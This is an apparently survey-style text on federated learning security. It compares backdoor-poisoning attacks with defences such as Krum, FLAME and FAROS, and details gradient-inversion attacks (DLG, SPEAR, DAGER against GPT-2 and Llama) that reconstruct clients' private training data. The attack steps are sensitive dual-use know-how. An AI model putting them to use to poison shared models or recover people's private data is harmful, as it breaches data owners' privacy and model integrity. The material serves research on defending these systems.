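Krum and Multi-Krum both rely on honest updates being close together. In tests by Wang and colleagues, Krum kept out the backdoor but also excluded honest clients with unusual data. They gave their Southwest Airlines photographs to the attacker and, with correct labels, to ten honest clients. Krum never selected any of the eleven, and Multi-Krum selected the honest ones occasionally, when several were in the same round. In another test, Krum excluded an honest client with 588 correctly labelled photographs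 of another airline's planes, and the shared model did badly on those planes.

An attacker can also move its update close enough to the honest ones for Krum to select it. Let $w_m$ be the model the attacker wants and $w_b$ the average of the honest models. Fenaux and colleagues had the attacker submit

$$w_m' = \alpha\, w_m + (1 - \alpha)\, w_b$$

with the largest $\alpha$ that Krum would still accept, which it found by simulating the server's choice. One client of 20 reached a success rate of 97%. Krum then helps the attacker, because the selected update becomes the new model without any averaging. Unlike the attack on clipping, however, this one depends on seeing the honest updates, and an ordinary client would have to guess them from its own data.

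### Grouping updates and looking inside them

FLAME (2022) combines three steps:

1. The server groups updates by direction and discards those outside the main group.
2. It clips the remaining updates to the median size in that round.
3. It averages them and adds noise.

The first two steps complement each other. Grouping by direction would miss an update that has been multiplied by ten, because its direction is unchanged, but clipping removes the extra size. Clipping would not stop an update of ordinary size that points in an unusual direction, but grouping may reject it. Using the median update size as the clipping limit also means the server doesn't have to choose a limit in advance.

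An attacker can still send updates of ordinary size and nearly ordinary direction. Fenaux and colleagues trained malicious clients to send updates that stayed close to those of the honest group, were as large as the clipping allowed, and planted the backdoor. With two malicious clients out of 20, the success rate was 56%, and with eight it was 98%. On handwritten digits, a much simpler task with a smaller network, the attacker needed all eight malicious clients. The researchers suggest that a small network leaves less room to hide a backdoor.

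In DeepSight (2022), the server also groups updates, but it first analyses each client's model for signs of how it was trained, instead of comparing raw parameters. It then excludes models that seem to contain a well-trained backdoor. Attackers who poison only a small part of their data may leave weaker signs, and an honest client whose data cover only one or two classes can look suspicious.

### Using clean data on the server

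All these rules use the majority of updates as the standard for what is honest. In FLTrust (2020), the server instead trains on its own small, clean dataset each round and compares the direction of every client's update with that of its own. It gives more weight to updates that point the same way, gives none to those that point the opposite way, and rescales them all to the size of its own update. In principle, this can work even when most clients are malicious.

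The assumption that the server has suitable data can fail. Dao, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) object in *BackFed* that federated learning exists because the server is not supposed to hold such data. If the server's sample is unrepresentative, the server will also mistrust honest clients whose data differ from that sample. Fenaux and colleagues reply that a little data is enough, and that it could come from public sources, users who volunteer it, or one trusted client.

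They instead use the clean data to continue training the shared model after aggregation. They reason that filters stop updates that differ strongly from honest ones, while further clean training erases backdoors that changed the model only slightly. An attacker facing only one of these defences can choose an attack strength that defeats it, but no strength works against both together if the ranges they stop overlap.

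Clean data equal to 4% of the training set, less than one client held, were enough for the extra training. When eight of 20 clients were malicious, combining this training with FLAME, Krum or Multi-Metrics (a filter that uses several distance measures) kept the attack's success rate below 36%. Accuracy was between 75% and 80%, compared with 83% for an undefended model under attack.

Clipping plus clean training failed against four malicious clients, and median-of-means plus clean training failed against two. The researchers counted a backdoor as defeated when its success rate stayed below 50%. That threshold is lenient for a task like reading stop signs, where a backdoor that works a third of the time could still matter. They also tested only attacks designed against the filters alone, and relied on a theoretical argument to claim that no other attack would do better.

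### Can a server guarantee robustness?

Certified defences aim to replace tests against known attacks with a mathematical guarantee. In CRFL (certifiably robust federated learning, 2021), the server limits the size of the shared model's parameters and adds random noise to them during training. To classify an input, it makes many noisy copies of the final model and takes their most common prediction. If that prediction leads by a wide enough margin, it would have been the same without the poisoning, provided the attack stayed below a certain strength.

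The noise makes the guarantee possible because two slightly different models become hard to tell apart once each has enough noise added. A small amount of poisoning can therefore change the vote only by a bounded amount.

The guarantee applies to one input at a time, and an input with a close vote gets none. It also doesn't hold if too many clients are malicious or the trigger changes the input too much. Shejwalkar and colleagues measured 64.1% accuracy with CRFL, compared with 86.6% for plain averaging. They also consider the memory needed for the many copies an obstacle on phones. Wang and colleagues show theoretically that certifying a model against backdoors is at least as hard as certifying it against adversarial examples, which remains a hard problem.

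### Comparing the defences

Researchers who propose a defence usually test it in settings they chose themselves. Dao and colleagues built BackFed to test 14 attacks and 17 defences in a common framework. They also found mistakes in earlier code. The published code for A3FL, an attack that keeps adapting its trigger, allowed pixel values that no real image could have, and correcting this made the attack significantly weaker.

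Their main CIFAR-10 experiment had 100 clients with non-IID data, and the server picked ten at random each round. The attacker controlled ten of the 100. The attack began after the model had converged and lasted 300 rounds, during which each malicious client the server picked poisoned 20 of every 64 training images. In a separate test, the malicious clients acted in only one round but magnified their updates. The table shows attack success rates, averaged over the last 30 rounds for the repeated attacks.

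| Defence | Repeated, fixed trigger | Repeated, rare real images | Repeated, A3FL trigger | One round, magnified, fixed trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (plain average) | 58% | 47% | 97% | 99% |
| Norm clipping | 49% | 47% | 90% | 0% |
| Median | 60% | 51% | 99% | 50% |
| Trimmed mean | 83% | 57% | 100% | 1% |
| Krum | 5% | 33% | 32% | 76% |
| Multi-Krum | 12% | 35% | 61% | not reported |
| FLAME | 84% | 58% | 100% | not reported |
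| DeepSight | 68% | 50% | 97% | not reported |

Clipping and the trimmed mean stop a single magnified attack almost completely but do little against patient attackers who send ordinary-looking updates. Krum works against the patient attackers but does little against the magnified attack. Dao and colleagues explain that Krum gave the magnified updates good scores because they were close to one another, even though they were far from the honest ones.

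Attacks succeeded often under the trimmed mean and FLAME partly because these defenses also discarded some of the honest training. FLAME caught only 12% of the malicious updates with the fixed trigger, and in rounds without an attacker it discarded 39% of the honest updates. Multi-Krum did well, but the researchers told the server how many malicious updates each round contained, which a real server would not know.

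IBA, the attack with the strongest optimised trigger, reached a 100% success rate against every defence in the table. But its trigger already fooled the model up to 60% of the time before any poisoning began. A server cannot prevent those errors by filtering updates, because poisoned updates do not cause them.

The ranking of defences changes with the data. On handwritten characters from 3,550 people, with 30 clients per round, DeepSight detected 94% of the malicious updates with the fixed trigger, compared with 10% on CIFAR-10, while Multi-Krum detected 26%, compared with 83%. In the server-based experiments of *BackDFL*, Multi-Krum and FLAME held the attack's success rate to about 16% to 21%, while DeepSight, clipping and weak differential privacy left the model vulnerable. The two benchmarks use different attacks and settings, so it is hard to say which difference explains their conflicting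 results for FLAME. An operator would have to test a defence on data like its own.

Defences also lower the model's accuracy when nobody attacks. In BackFed's runs without attackers, plain averaging gave an accuracy of 74.8%, clipping 73.3%, the trimmed mean 70.8%, Krum 68.2% and the median 54.1%. Shejwalkar and colleagues had found a much smaller loss with the median, from 86.6% to 84.2%, so the loss also depends on the setting.

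### A recent defence: FAROS

Newer methods try to adapt to the attack. *FAROS* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) is based on the idea that a stealthy backdoor may show up in only a few parameters. The server puts all updates on a common scale, then raises each entry to a power, keeping its sign, to make the largest entries stand out more. With a power of 2, entries of 0.9 and 0.1 become 0.81 and 0.01, so the larger is 81 times the smaller instead of 9 times.

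The power changes every round:

$$\varphi_t = 1 + (\varphi_{\max} - 1)\, e^{-k D_t}$$

$D_t$ measures how much the updates disagree in direction, and $k$ sets how quickly the power falls as disagreement grows. When the updates are similar, any attack must be subtle, so the server uses a high power to exaggerate their differences. It lowers the power when the updates differ a lot, to avoid penalising honest clients with unusual data. It then finds the few clients whose updates agree most with everyone else's, averages those updates as a reference point, and keeps the clients closest to it.

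Hu and colleagues simulated 200 clients with non-IID data, 20 of which took part in each round. On CIFAR-10, the FAROS defense reduced the success rate of model replacement from 65.2% to 0.5%, with an accuracy of 85.1%, about the same as plain averaging. For edge-case attacks that limit the size of their updates, FAROS reduced the success rate from 63.7% to 2.7% according to the paper's results table, or 4.7% according to its text. Multi-Krum reduced it to 56.7%, and weak differential privacy reduced it to 15.8% but lowered accuracy from 88.2% to 72.1%.

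These are good results against three attacks published in 2018 and 2020. The comparison does not include A3FL or IBA, which did well in BackFed, or an attacker who knows how FAROS works. Such an attacker might make its updates disagree so that the server exaggerates less. FAROS also assumes that most clients in every round are honest and resemble one another more than they resemble the attackers, the same assumption that fails for Krum.

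### How many attackers are realistic?

Most of these experiments give the attacker at least 5% of the clients. Sun and colleagues objected to such figures in 2019. In their tests, backdoors became much less effective when fewer than 1% of clients were malicious, and they concluded that an attacker needs many clients for reasonable success.

Shejwalkar and colleagues, some of whom work at Google, developed the objection in detail. To control a quarter of the clients of a phone keyboard with a billion installations, an attacker would need to control 250 million phones. Altering updates directly requires breaking into each phone, avoiding malware detection, and keeping up with changes to the app. Anyone able to do that at scale could earn more from stolen passwords or advertising fraud. Shejwalkar and colleagues estimate that attackers could realistically control at most 0.01% of clients if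 they alter updates, and 0.1% if they only feed the app bad data.

The percentage of clients that attackers control matters because it equals their average share of each round's result if the server picks clients at random, weights them equally and clips their updates. This holds however many clients the server picks. An attacker who controls 0.01% of the phones therefore has, on average, a thousandth of the influence of one who controls one hospital in a consortium of ten.

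In experiments with up to 34,000 simulated clients, attacks at these realistic levels lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point when the server used clipping, Multi-Krum or the trimmed mean. Shejwalkar and colleagues concluded that defences needing little computation are enough. Clipping takes about as much computation as plain averaging, while Multi-Krum compares every pair of updates, or about 12.5 million pairs in a round with 5,000 phones.

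However, their experiments tested untargeted poisoning, which tries to make the model worse on all inputs. Honest clients have plenty of data to correct that kind of damage, but often too little to correct a backdoor. The same paper acknowledges in an appendix that simple mislabelling can plant a backdoor despite leading defences. The experimental results therefore don't apply to backdoors, although the argument about the cost of attacking phones does.

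Wang and colleagues responded directly to Sun and colleagues with their edge-case attacks. Attackers who took part in fewer rounds needed longer to plant the backdoor, but still succeeded if training continued long enough. The image attacks that got past clipping used one attacker among ten clients in every tenth round, a share of 1%, which would be ten million phones in a system of a billion. The eight Reddit users in the experiments of Bagdasaryan and colleagues fall just within the 0.01% limit, but they sent magnified updates to a server that did not clip them. The case for clipping in very large phone systems therefore looks fairly strong, though nobody in this exchange tested clipping against the best backdoors with realistic numbers of attackers.

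A consortium of organisations is different, because a single malicious member out of a hundred is already 1% of the participants. Shejwalkar and colleagues argue that malicious members are unlikely, because banks and hospitals sign contracts, employ professionals to maintain their software, and face criminal liability, and an outsider would have to stay inside their systems for a long time to keep altering updates. They therefore tested only bad data supplied by the organisations' own customers, which had no effect even when the server used plain averaging. For a member that does turn malicious or lose control of its systems, the closest evidence is the experiment by Fenaux and colleagues, in which one client out of 20 defeated clipping.

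## How can training data be read out of a gradient?

The individual updates that help a server filter out backdoors also contain information about the clients' data. An attacker who receives a gradient and knows which model it came from can try to reconstruct the training examples, which in the simplest case takes a single division.

### One example and one linear layer

A linear layer, also called a fully connected layer, multiplies its input $x$ by a table of weights $W$ and adds a list of constants $b$, called biases. Its $i$-th output is $y_i = W_i x + b_i$, where $W_i$ is the $i$-th row of the table. As Fowl, Geiping and colleagues (2021) explain in *Robbing the Fed*, the gradient of such a layer gives away its input. By the chain rule, the slopes of the loss $L$ are

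$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial W_i} = \frac{\partial L}{\partial y_i}\, x \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial b_i} = \frac{\partial L}{\partial y_i}$$

A row of the weight gradient is therefore the input multiplied by the corresponding bias gradient. The client sends both, so the attacker can recover the input by dividing the row by that bias gradient.

Suppose the input is (3, 1) and the bias gradient for some row is 0.5. The client sends (1.5, 0.5) as the gradient of that row's weights, and the attacker computes (1.5, 0.5) / 0.5 = (3, 1). This works for any row with a non-zero bias gradient.

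*Inverting Gradients* (Geiping, Bauermeister and colleagues, 2020) extended this result to networks with several fully connected layers. However, image classifiers usually begin with convolutional layers, which slide small filters across the image, and have a linear layer only at the end. Dividing the gradients at that last layer returns the features that the earlier layers computed from the image, so the attacker still has to reconstruct the image from those features.

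Batches cause a more general problem because the client adds up or averages the gradients of all their examples. Suppose the batch also contains the input (1, 5), with a bias gradient of 1.5 in the same row. Its weight gradient is (1.5, 7.5), so the sums are (3, 8) for the weights and 2 for the bias. Dividing the weight sums by the bias sum now gives (1.5, 4), which is a quarter of the first input plus three quarters of the second. The attacker cannot tell from this row alone which two inputs were mixed.

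Sometimes a row of the gradient contains only one example even though the batch has many. A ReLU, a function that leaves positive values unchanged and turns negative ones into zero, often follows a linear layer. Each output of the layer, together with its ReLU, is called a neuron. An example that gives a neuron a negative value does not activate it and contributes nothing to the neuron's gradient. If just one example in the batch activates a neuron, division returns that example exactly.

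### Reading the label from the signs

The last layer of a classifier reveals the label of a single example even more easily. The classifier turns its outputs into a probability $p_i$ for each class $i$, and the usual loss, cross-entropy, is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the correct class $c$. The slope of this loss for output $i$ is

$$g_i = \begin{cases} p_i - 1 & \text{if } i = c \\ p_i & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

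Probabilities lie between 0 and 1, so only the correct class has a negative slope. If the model gives three classes probabilities of 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1 and the first is correct, the slopes are −0.8, 0.7 and 0.1. When the last layer has biases, their gradients equal these slopes. Otherwise the attacker can use the weight gradients, where each row is one class's slope $g_i$ times the same list of features. Features that come out of a ReLU are never negative, so the row with negative entries belongs to the correct class.

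Zhao, Mopuri and Bilen (2020), in *iDLG*, tested this rule 1,000 times on each of three image datasets and recovered the correct label every time. An earlier attack, which guessed the label and the image together, got 79% to 90% of the labels right.

In a batch, the entry for each class is the sum of the probabilities the model gave that class, minus the number of examples that belong to it. A negative entry proves that the class is present, but a class can also be present when its entry is positive. Huang, Gupta and colleagues (2021) point out in *Evaluating Gradient Inversion Attacks and Defenses in Federated Learning* that the batch methods of the time could not tell how many images shared a label. Repeated labels are common when there are only ten classes.

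### Searching for data that match the gradient

When division is not enough, an attacker can search for data that would have produced the observed gradient. Zhu, Liu and Han (2019), in *Deep Leakage from Gradients*, introduced the standard method. The attacker

1. fills a dummy input $x'$ and a dummy label $y'$ with random noise,
2. computes the gradient that they would produce on the shared model,
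3. measures how far this is from the observed gradient,
4. changes the dummy input and label slightly to reduce the distance, and repeats from step 2.

The objective is

$$\min_{x',\,y'}\ \lVert \nabla_W L(x', y') - \nabla_W L(x, y) \rVert^2$$

where $x$ and $y$ are the client's real input and label. In normal training the data stay fixed and the parameters change, whereas here the parameters stay fixed and the data change.

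Zhu and colleagues recovered digits, small photographs and faces almost perfectly. For text, they adjusted the lists of numbers that represent words inside the model, then replaced each list with the closest real word. They tested this on gradients from the language model BERT and recovered sentences from a conference website almost word for word after 30 steps.

These experiments used favourable conditions. The networks were untrained, and the researchers had replaced ReLUs with a smooth function because the attack needs the slope of a slope, which behaves badly at a ReLU's corner. Geiping and colleagues adapted the search to more realistic image networks. Writing $g'$ for the dummy gradient and $g$ for the observed one, their objective is

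$$\min_{x'}\ 1 - \frac{\langle g', g \rangle}{\lVert g' \rVert\, \lVert g \rVert} + \alpha\, \mathrm{TV}(x')$$

The fraction is the cosine similarity, which equals 1 when the two gradients point in the same direction, whatever their sizes. The researchers reasoned that a gradient's size mainly reflects how well the model already fits an example, while its direction carries more information about the example's content. The last term is an image prior, an assumption about what images usually look like. TV, or total variation, measures the differences between neighbouring pixels, so the term penalises speckled images, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalty. The attack assumes the attacker already knows the labels.

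Researchers often compare reconstructions by peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), measured in decibels, which is higher when the copy is closer to the original. On a trained network with ReLUs, the new method averaged 14.0 decibels and the older one 6.9. But on the small, smooth, untrained network used in earlier work, the older method did better, with 46 decibels against 18.

In a test on ten images, the new search algorithm improved reconstruction more than the new objective did. Going back to the older algorithm lowered the PSNR from 20.1 to 5.1, while going back to squared distance lowered it to 15.1. Removing the image prior made almost no difference.

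Larger batches make the search harder because they add unknown values while the number of entries in the gradient stays the same. A batch of 100 colour photographs of 32 by 32 pixels has 307,200 unknown values. The order of the examples does not affect the gradient, so a batch of eight has 40,320 equally good solutions, one for each ordering. Zhu and colleagues suspected that this also made the search harder, and they made it more stable by adjusting one example at a time.

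Averaging gradients over a batch hides some examples better than others. When Geiping and colleagues tried to reconstruct 100 photographs from their averaged gradient, most of the results were unrecognisable, but a few clearly showed the original object.

Depth can also hinder the attack, because each additional layer makes the relation between the input and the gradient more complicated, but it gives little protection against a good search. Geiping and colleagues found that their attack got only slightly worse in deeper networks, and they reconstructed recognisable photographs from a trained network with 152 layers. Their results varied greatly between images, and they recovered almost nothing of a picture of a black swan. Chen and Campbell (2022), in *Analysing Training-Data Leakage from Gradients through Linear Systems and Gradient Matching*, traced part of the leakage to the network's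 architecture, but said that the theory of when such attacks fail is incomplete.

A stronger prior can supply some of what the gradient leaves out. Jeon, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient Inversion with Generative Image Prior*, used a model that generates realistic images to limit the search to plausible pictures. They also showed that an attacker without such a model can learn one from the gradients it sees during training. However, the prior can also fill gaps with realistic details that were not in the original image.

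An attacker can match the gradient perfectly and still recover the wrong data. *Gradient Inversion in Federated Reinforcement Learning* (He and Anle, 2025) studies agents that learn from records of a state, an action, a reward and the next state. Different records can produce the same gradient, and some describe transitions that could never happen. The paper's attack therefore penalizes impossible rewards and transitions.

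### Recovering a whole batch exactly

Until 2024, a passive attacker could exactly recover only single examples. *SPEAR* (Dimitrov, Baader and colleagues, 2024) describes the first attack that recovers whole batches exactly. It relies on about half of the ReLU outputs being zero for each example at the start of training.

This example uses the two inputs from before, (3, 1) and (1, 5), and six neurons. The attacker does not know the slopes in the second and third columns, but can calculate the last column from the gradient.

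| Neuron | Slope for (3, 1) | Slope for (1, 5) | Weight gradient | Bias gradient | Weight ÷ bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0 | (1.5, 0.5) | 0.5 | (3, 1) |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1.5 | (3, 8) | 2 | (1.5, 4) |
| 3 | 0 | 0.2 | (0.2, 1) | 0.2 | (1, 5) |
| 4 | 0.1 | 0 | (0.3, 0.1) | 0.1 | (3, 1) |
| 5 | 0.3 | 0.1 | (1, 0.8) | 0.4 | (2.5, 2) |
| 6 | 0 | 0.4 | (0.4, 2) | 0.4 | (1, 5) |

Unlike the mixtures, the true inputs appear more than once. In a larger batch, however, very few neurons respond to only one example. If each example activates each neuron with probability one half, the chance that exactly one of 20 examples activates a given neuron is about 1 in 52,000. SPEAR therefore looks for a group of neurons that one example does not activate.

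Let $G$ be the weight gradient of a layer with $m$ neurons, $X$ the table of the $b$ inputs in the batch, one per column, and $D$ the table of slopes, with one row per neuron and one column per example. Then

$$G = D X^\top$$

The attacker knows $G$ but neither $D$ nor $X$. It proceeds as follows:

1. It factors $G$ into two tables, $G = AR$, where $A$ has $b$ columns. The number of columns needed also reveals the batch size.
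2. Many such factorisations exist, but they are all related. There is an unknown square matrix $Q$ for which $D = AQ$ and $X^\top = Q^{-1}R$, so finding $Q$ reveals the inputs.
3. To find a column of $Q$, the attacker picks $b - 1$ rows of $A$ at random and calculates the vector $q$ whose product with each of them is zero.
4. It then computes $Aq$ for all the neurons. If some example left all the chosen neurons inactive, $Aq$ is a multiple of that example's column in $D$, and about half of its entries are zero. Otherwise $Aq$ is usually a mixture with far fewer zeros, and the attacker discards it.
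5. Once it has $b$ different columns, it uses the bias gradient to find their correct scale and calculates the inputs.

The attacker can check the result by testing whether the recovered inputs activate exactly the neurons that the slopes imply. The attacker doesn't need to know what the data look like, but the batch must be no larger than the number of neurons or the number of values in each input.

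The weakness of this attack is the number of guesses in step 3, which is expected to be about 180,000 for a batch of 16 and roughly doubles with each additional example. Dimitrov and colleagues ran the guesses in parallel on a graphics processor. With batches of 20 images and 200 neurons per layer, they recovered 99% of the batches in under three minutes each, even for photographs of 720 by 720 pixels. With batches of 24, the success rate fell to 63%, because more batches needed over two billion guesses. A layer with 2,000 neurons needed about a twentieth as many guesses.

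*SPEAR++* (Bakarsky, Dimitrov and colleagues, October 2025) replaces the guessing with a search. The attacker looks for a vector $q$ of length 1 that minimises the sum of the absolute values in $Aq$, which favours vectors that produce many zeros. It repeats the search from up to a million random starting points and keeps the distinct solutions. The table shows the share of 100 batches of CIFAR-10 photographs that this attack recovered almost perfectly.

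| Neurons per layer | Batch size | Batches recovered |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 20 | 95% |
| 200 | 25 | 77% |
| 200 | 30 | 25% |
| 1,000 | 65 | 100% |
| 1,000 | 100 | 41% |
| 4,000 | 150 | 100% |
| 4,000 | 210 | 7% |

A different search algorithm raised the last figure to 77%. The largest gains came in wide layers, while at 200 neurons the new attack handled batches only slightly larger than SPEAR could. Width still matters because a layer with more neurons gives the attacker more evidence for telling a true column from a mixture.

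Both attacks depend on a fully connected layer with a ReLU. If the layer comes after convolutional layers, the attacker recovers exact features but still needs an approximate method to turn them into images. Bakarsky and colleagues found that their attack can also work on updates from several local training steps.

### Recovering text from a transformer

Text is hard to recover by gradual adjustment because there are no intermediate steps between one word and another. But the number of possible words is limited, so an attacker can test them one by one. *DAGER* (Petrov, Dimitrov and colleagues, 2024) does this for transformers, the type of network used in today's large language models.

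A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each as an embedding, a list of $d$ numbers. An attention layer then combines information from different tokens. This layer begins with linear layers that take the embeddings as input, so its weight gradient is again a sum of inputs multiplied by slopes. If the batch contains fewer than $d$ tokens in total, their embeddings normally span the same space as the columns of the gradient.

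In three dimensions, for example, the embeddings of two tokens define a plane through the origin. The attacker can calculate this plane from the gradient. The embedding of any other token will almost certainly lie off the plane, so the attacker can test a token by measuring its distance from it. Recovering the text takes two stages:

1. The attacker tests every token in the vocabulary at every position against the gradient of the first attention layer. This leaves a short list of tokens for each position.
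2. It builds sentences by adding one token at a time. After each addition, it calculates what the second attention layer would receive and tests that against the second layer's gradient. It keeps only the beginnings that pass.

The second stage is fast in models such as GPT-2 and Llama because the layer's input at each position depends only on the tokens up to that point. The attacker can therefore reject a wrong beginning before guessing the rest of the sentence. In one batch of 32 sentences, the first stage reduced GPT-2's 50,000 possible starting tokens to fewer than 300, and the second narrowed those to the 32 correct ones.

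Petrov and colleagues measured success by the word overlap between the original and recovered texts, averaged over 100 batches. The texts came from film reviews and a collection of example sentences for grammar research.

| Model | Embedding size $d$ | Batch of 32 | Batch of 64 | Batch of 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 768 | 98–100% | 3–100% | 0–30% |
| Llama 2, 7 billion parameters | 4,096 | 99.9–100% | 98–99.9% | 98–99.7% |

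The ranges cover three datasets. GPT-2's results drop sharply when the number of tokens nears or exceeds 768, which happens sooner with longer sentences. Larger models have longer embeddings, so they leak more text at once. The limit is on the total number of tokens, and the texts tested were mostly short sentences. A batch of 128 documents with 500 tokens each would contain 64,000 tokens, far too many for exact recovery from this Llama model.

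Models like BERT are harder to attack because every position depends on the whole sentence, so the attacker cannot discard wrong beginnings early. Recovery was perfect for single sentences but fell to between 37% and 74% for batches of eight. The attack also works when clients train only a small set of added parameters. In a test on Llama 2, where this set was fairly large for its kind, the attack recovered about 95% of the words.

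### When the server chooses the model

A server that is willing to cheat can choose parameters that separate the examples, while a passive attacker has to work with the neurons the model already has. Geiping and colleagues describe a crude version, in which the server sets the convolutional layers to pass an image unchanged to the final linear layer. A client would probably notice such strange parameters, but it would have more trouble noticing that the server had swapped two rows of the last layer. The swap makes the model confuse two classes, which produces larger gradients and clearer reconstructions.

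Fowl and colleagues designed a more systematic attack. The server gives the model a linear layer in which every neuron measures the same property of an image, such as its average brightness. The neurons differ only in their biases, so each activates above a different brightness level.

Suppose a batch has three images with brightness 0.3, 0.5 and 0.8. One neuron activates above 0.4 and the next above 0.6. The first neuron's gradient contains the images with brightness 0.5 and 0.8, and the second neuron's contains only the brightest. Subtracting the second gradient from the first leaves a scaled copy of the image with brightness 0.5, and dividing by the difference in the bias gradients recovers the image exactly. The subtraction works only if an image that activates both neurons contributes equally to both gradients, which the server can arrange through the layers that follow.

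The levels divide the range of brightness into bins, and the attack recovers every image that is alone in its bin. The server needs only a rough estimate of how brightness varies in the clients' data. With 156 bins, the attack should perfectly recover more than half of a batch of 64 images.

Very large batches do not prevent the attack. If a bin is so narrow that it receives one image in 4,096 on average, it will contain exactly one image from a batch of 4,096 about 37% of the time. The same applies when many clients' updates are added together, so summing updates is not enough to stop a cheating server.

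Boenisch and colleagues (2023) set the model's parameters so that some neurons activate for only one example in a batch, according to *No More Guessing* (Diana, Xu and colleagues, 2026). Simple division then recovers that example. The approach is less accurate when each example consists of only a few numbers.

### Knowing which reconstructions are correct

If two images fall into the same bin, the attacker recovers a blend of them and can usually see that something is wrong. A blend of two rows from a table is harder to recognise. For example, averaging a 30-year-old who earns $40,000 with a 50-year-old who earns $80,000 gives a 40-year-old who earns $60,000, which looks like a real record. In April 2026, Diana and colleagues published an attack that can tell real records from blends.

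The server again gives all the neurons in the first layer the same weights and different biases. Each neuron activates on one side of a boundary, and the boundaries cut the space of possible records into parallel slices. The server sets the later layers so that their neurons stay active for every record, which lets it correct for any difference in how strongly the signal reaches neighbouring first-layer neurons. Subtracting the corrected gradients of two neighbouring neurons gives a slice vector, which is a weighted sum of the records in one slice, or zero if the slice is empty.

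In the next round, the server cuts each occupied slice into thinner ones and randomly changes the last layer's weights. It then checks whether the old slice's vector is a combination of the new slices' vectors. If so, each occupied new slice contains exactly one record.

To see why this works, suppose the two inputs from before share a slice in the first round, with weights of 0.5 and 1.5. The slice vector is 0.5 × (3, 1) + 1.5 × (1, 5) = (3, 8). In the second round, the weights change to 0.4 and 0.6.

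- If the new boundary separates the records, the new slice vectors are (1.2, 0.4) and (0.6, 3). The old vector is 1.25 times one plus 2.5 times the other, so the check succeeds.
- If the records still share a slice, the new vector is (1.8, 3.4). No multiple of it equals (3, 8), so the check fails and the server keeps cutting.

A false success would require both weights to change by exactly the same factor. With random weights in the last layer, this has probability zero if the records in the slice are linearly independent, meaning none is a weighted sum of the others. Once a record is alone in its slice, the server recovers it by dividing the slice vector by the matching difference in bias gradients, and then solves for its label or target value.

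Diana and colleagues tested the attack on a client with 2,048 census records from California and a network with 1,000 neurons in its first layer. In each round, the client computed one gradient on all its records. The server recovered every record within 11 rounds and had confirmed them all by round 12, with no false reconstructions. An earlier attack by some of the same researchers needed 20 rounds, even with its settings tuned to the client's data. After four rounds of that earlier attack, the server had nearly 1,000 correct records and about 430 blends of different records, and it could not tell which were correct.

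The guarantee weakens when clients take several training steps before replying, because the boundaries move during training. In tests over 30 rounds, the server recovered between 25% and 84% of 1,024 records, depending on the number and size of the steps. Some reconstructions were now false, but in most settings fewer than a fifth were.

The attack also assumes that the client trains on whatever model it receives. It needs repeated access to the same client, so it threatens hospitals more than phones.

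### Membership inference

Membership inference only lets an attacker learn whether a record they already have was used in training, but it can still work when the gradient mixes examples too thoroughly for the attacker to recover whole ones.

An attacker can train a classifier to detect from a client's gradient whether the client's batch contained a particular record, a method Zhu and colleagues describe in their review of earlier work. The attacker collects data similar to the client's and forms many batches, adding the record to half of them. It computes each batch's gradient on the shared model and trains the classifier to distinguish gradients from batches with and without the record. It then runs the classifier on the client's real gradient. The same method can detect a property of the data, such as whether a batch of portraits includes someone wearing a hat.

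For text, the distance test in DAGER shows more directly whether a word was in the batch. If the embedding of a rare drug name lies well outside the space spanned by the gradient, the name was not in the batch. If the embedding lies inside that space, the name almost certainly was in the batch, as long as the batch has fewer tokens than the embedding has dimensions. A negative result applies only to that batch, because the client may have used the record in another round.

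## How much leaks in real training, and what stops it?

Most of the reconstructions described so far were done under conditions that favour the attacker: a single gradient, a small batch, small images and often an untrained network. Real clients usually take many training steps before they send an update, and in most rounds they train a model that already works fairly well. Both differences make reconstruction harder, but they don't guarantee privacy. Secure aggregation and differential privacy provide guarantees under conditions that a dishonest server or a small consortium may not meet.

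### Two assumptions behind the early attacks

In 2021, Huang and colleagues pointed out that the attack of Geiping and colleagues used two pieces of information that a server may not have. One was the labels. The other was the exact mean and variance of each feature over the client's private batch, which the attack's code gave to the attacker. Many image networks use these values to rescale features, a step called batch normalisation.

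Without those statistics, the attacker still recovered much of a batch of 16 CIFAR-10 photographs, though some details were missing. The attacker could no longer produce a recognisable copy of one large photograph from the ImageNet collection. Withholding the labels also made the copies worse.

Some clients give the statistics away, however. Networks with batch normalisation keep a running average of each mean, and clients may send it back with their update. Valadi, Beerens and colleagues (2025), in *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning*, undo the averaging. With the usual setting, the new running mean is 90% of the old one plus 10% of the batch's mean, so

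$$\mu_{batch} = 10\,\mu_{new} - 9\,\mu_{old}$$

If the server sent out a running mean of 2.0 and gets back 2.1, the mean of the private batch was 10 × 2.1 − 9 × 2.0 = 3.0. This is exact only if the client took a single training step.

### Many local steps

Du, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *SoK: On Gradient Leakage in Federated Learning*, measured how quickly extra local steps weaken the older attacks. They scored reconstructions with LPIPS, which uses a neural network to estimate how different two images look. A score of 0 means no difference, and they treated anything above 0.1 as unrecognisable. For four CIFAR-10 photographs, one leading attack scored 0.02 after one local step, 0.12 after two and 0.25 after eight.

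The older attacks fail because they treat the whole update as one gradient, computed at the model the server sent out. The server has only that model and the one the client returns, not the models in between.

In *NL-SME* (Xia, Yu and colleagues, 2025), the attacker searches for a better point at which to compute its dummy gradient. The search starts on the straight line between the two known models and can move off it, with a penalty for doing so. The attacker averages the dummy gradients at two points on either side of the point it reaches, adjusting these points and the dummy images together until the average matches the client's update. In *A Path Integral Surrogate for Multi-Step Gradient Inversion in Federated Learning* (Ghosh and Bhattacharya, 2026), the attacker instead draws a curve between the two models and averages the dummy gradients at seven points on it.

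The table gives the peak signal-to-noise ratio of the reconstructions in decibels, where higher values mean a closer match to the original data. It includes an attack from *Boosting Gradient Leakage Attacks* (Fan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) that is presented as working in realistic settings. The first three rows come from tests by Xia and colleagues, and the last comes from separate tests.

| Attack | Photographs, 100 steps | Photographs, 250 steps | Handwriting, 100 steps | Handwriting, 250 steps |
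|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geiping and colleagues | 14.9 | 12.0 | 16.4 | 13.3 |
| Fan and colleagues | 14.4 | 11.7 | 16.4 | 13.3 |
| Xia and colleagues | 26.1 | 23.9 | 24.2 | 22.7 |
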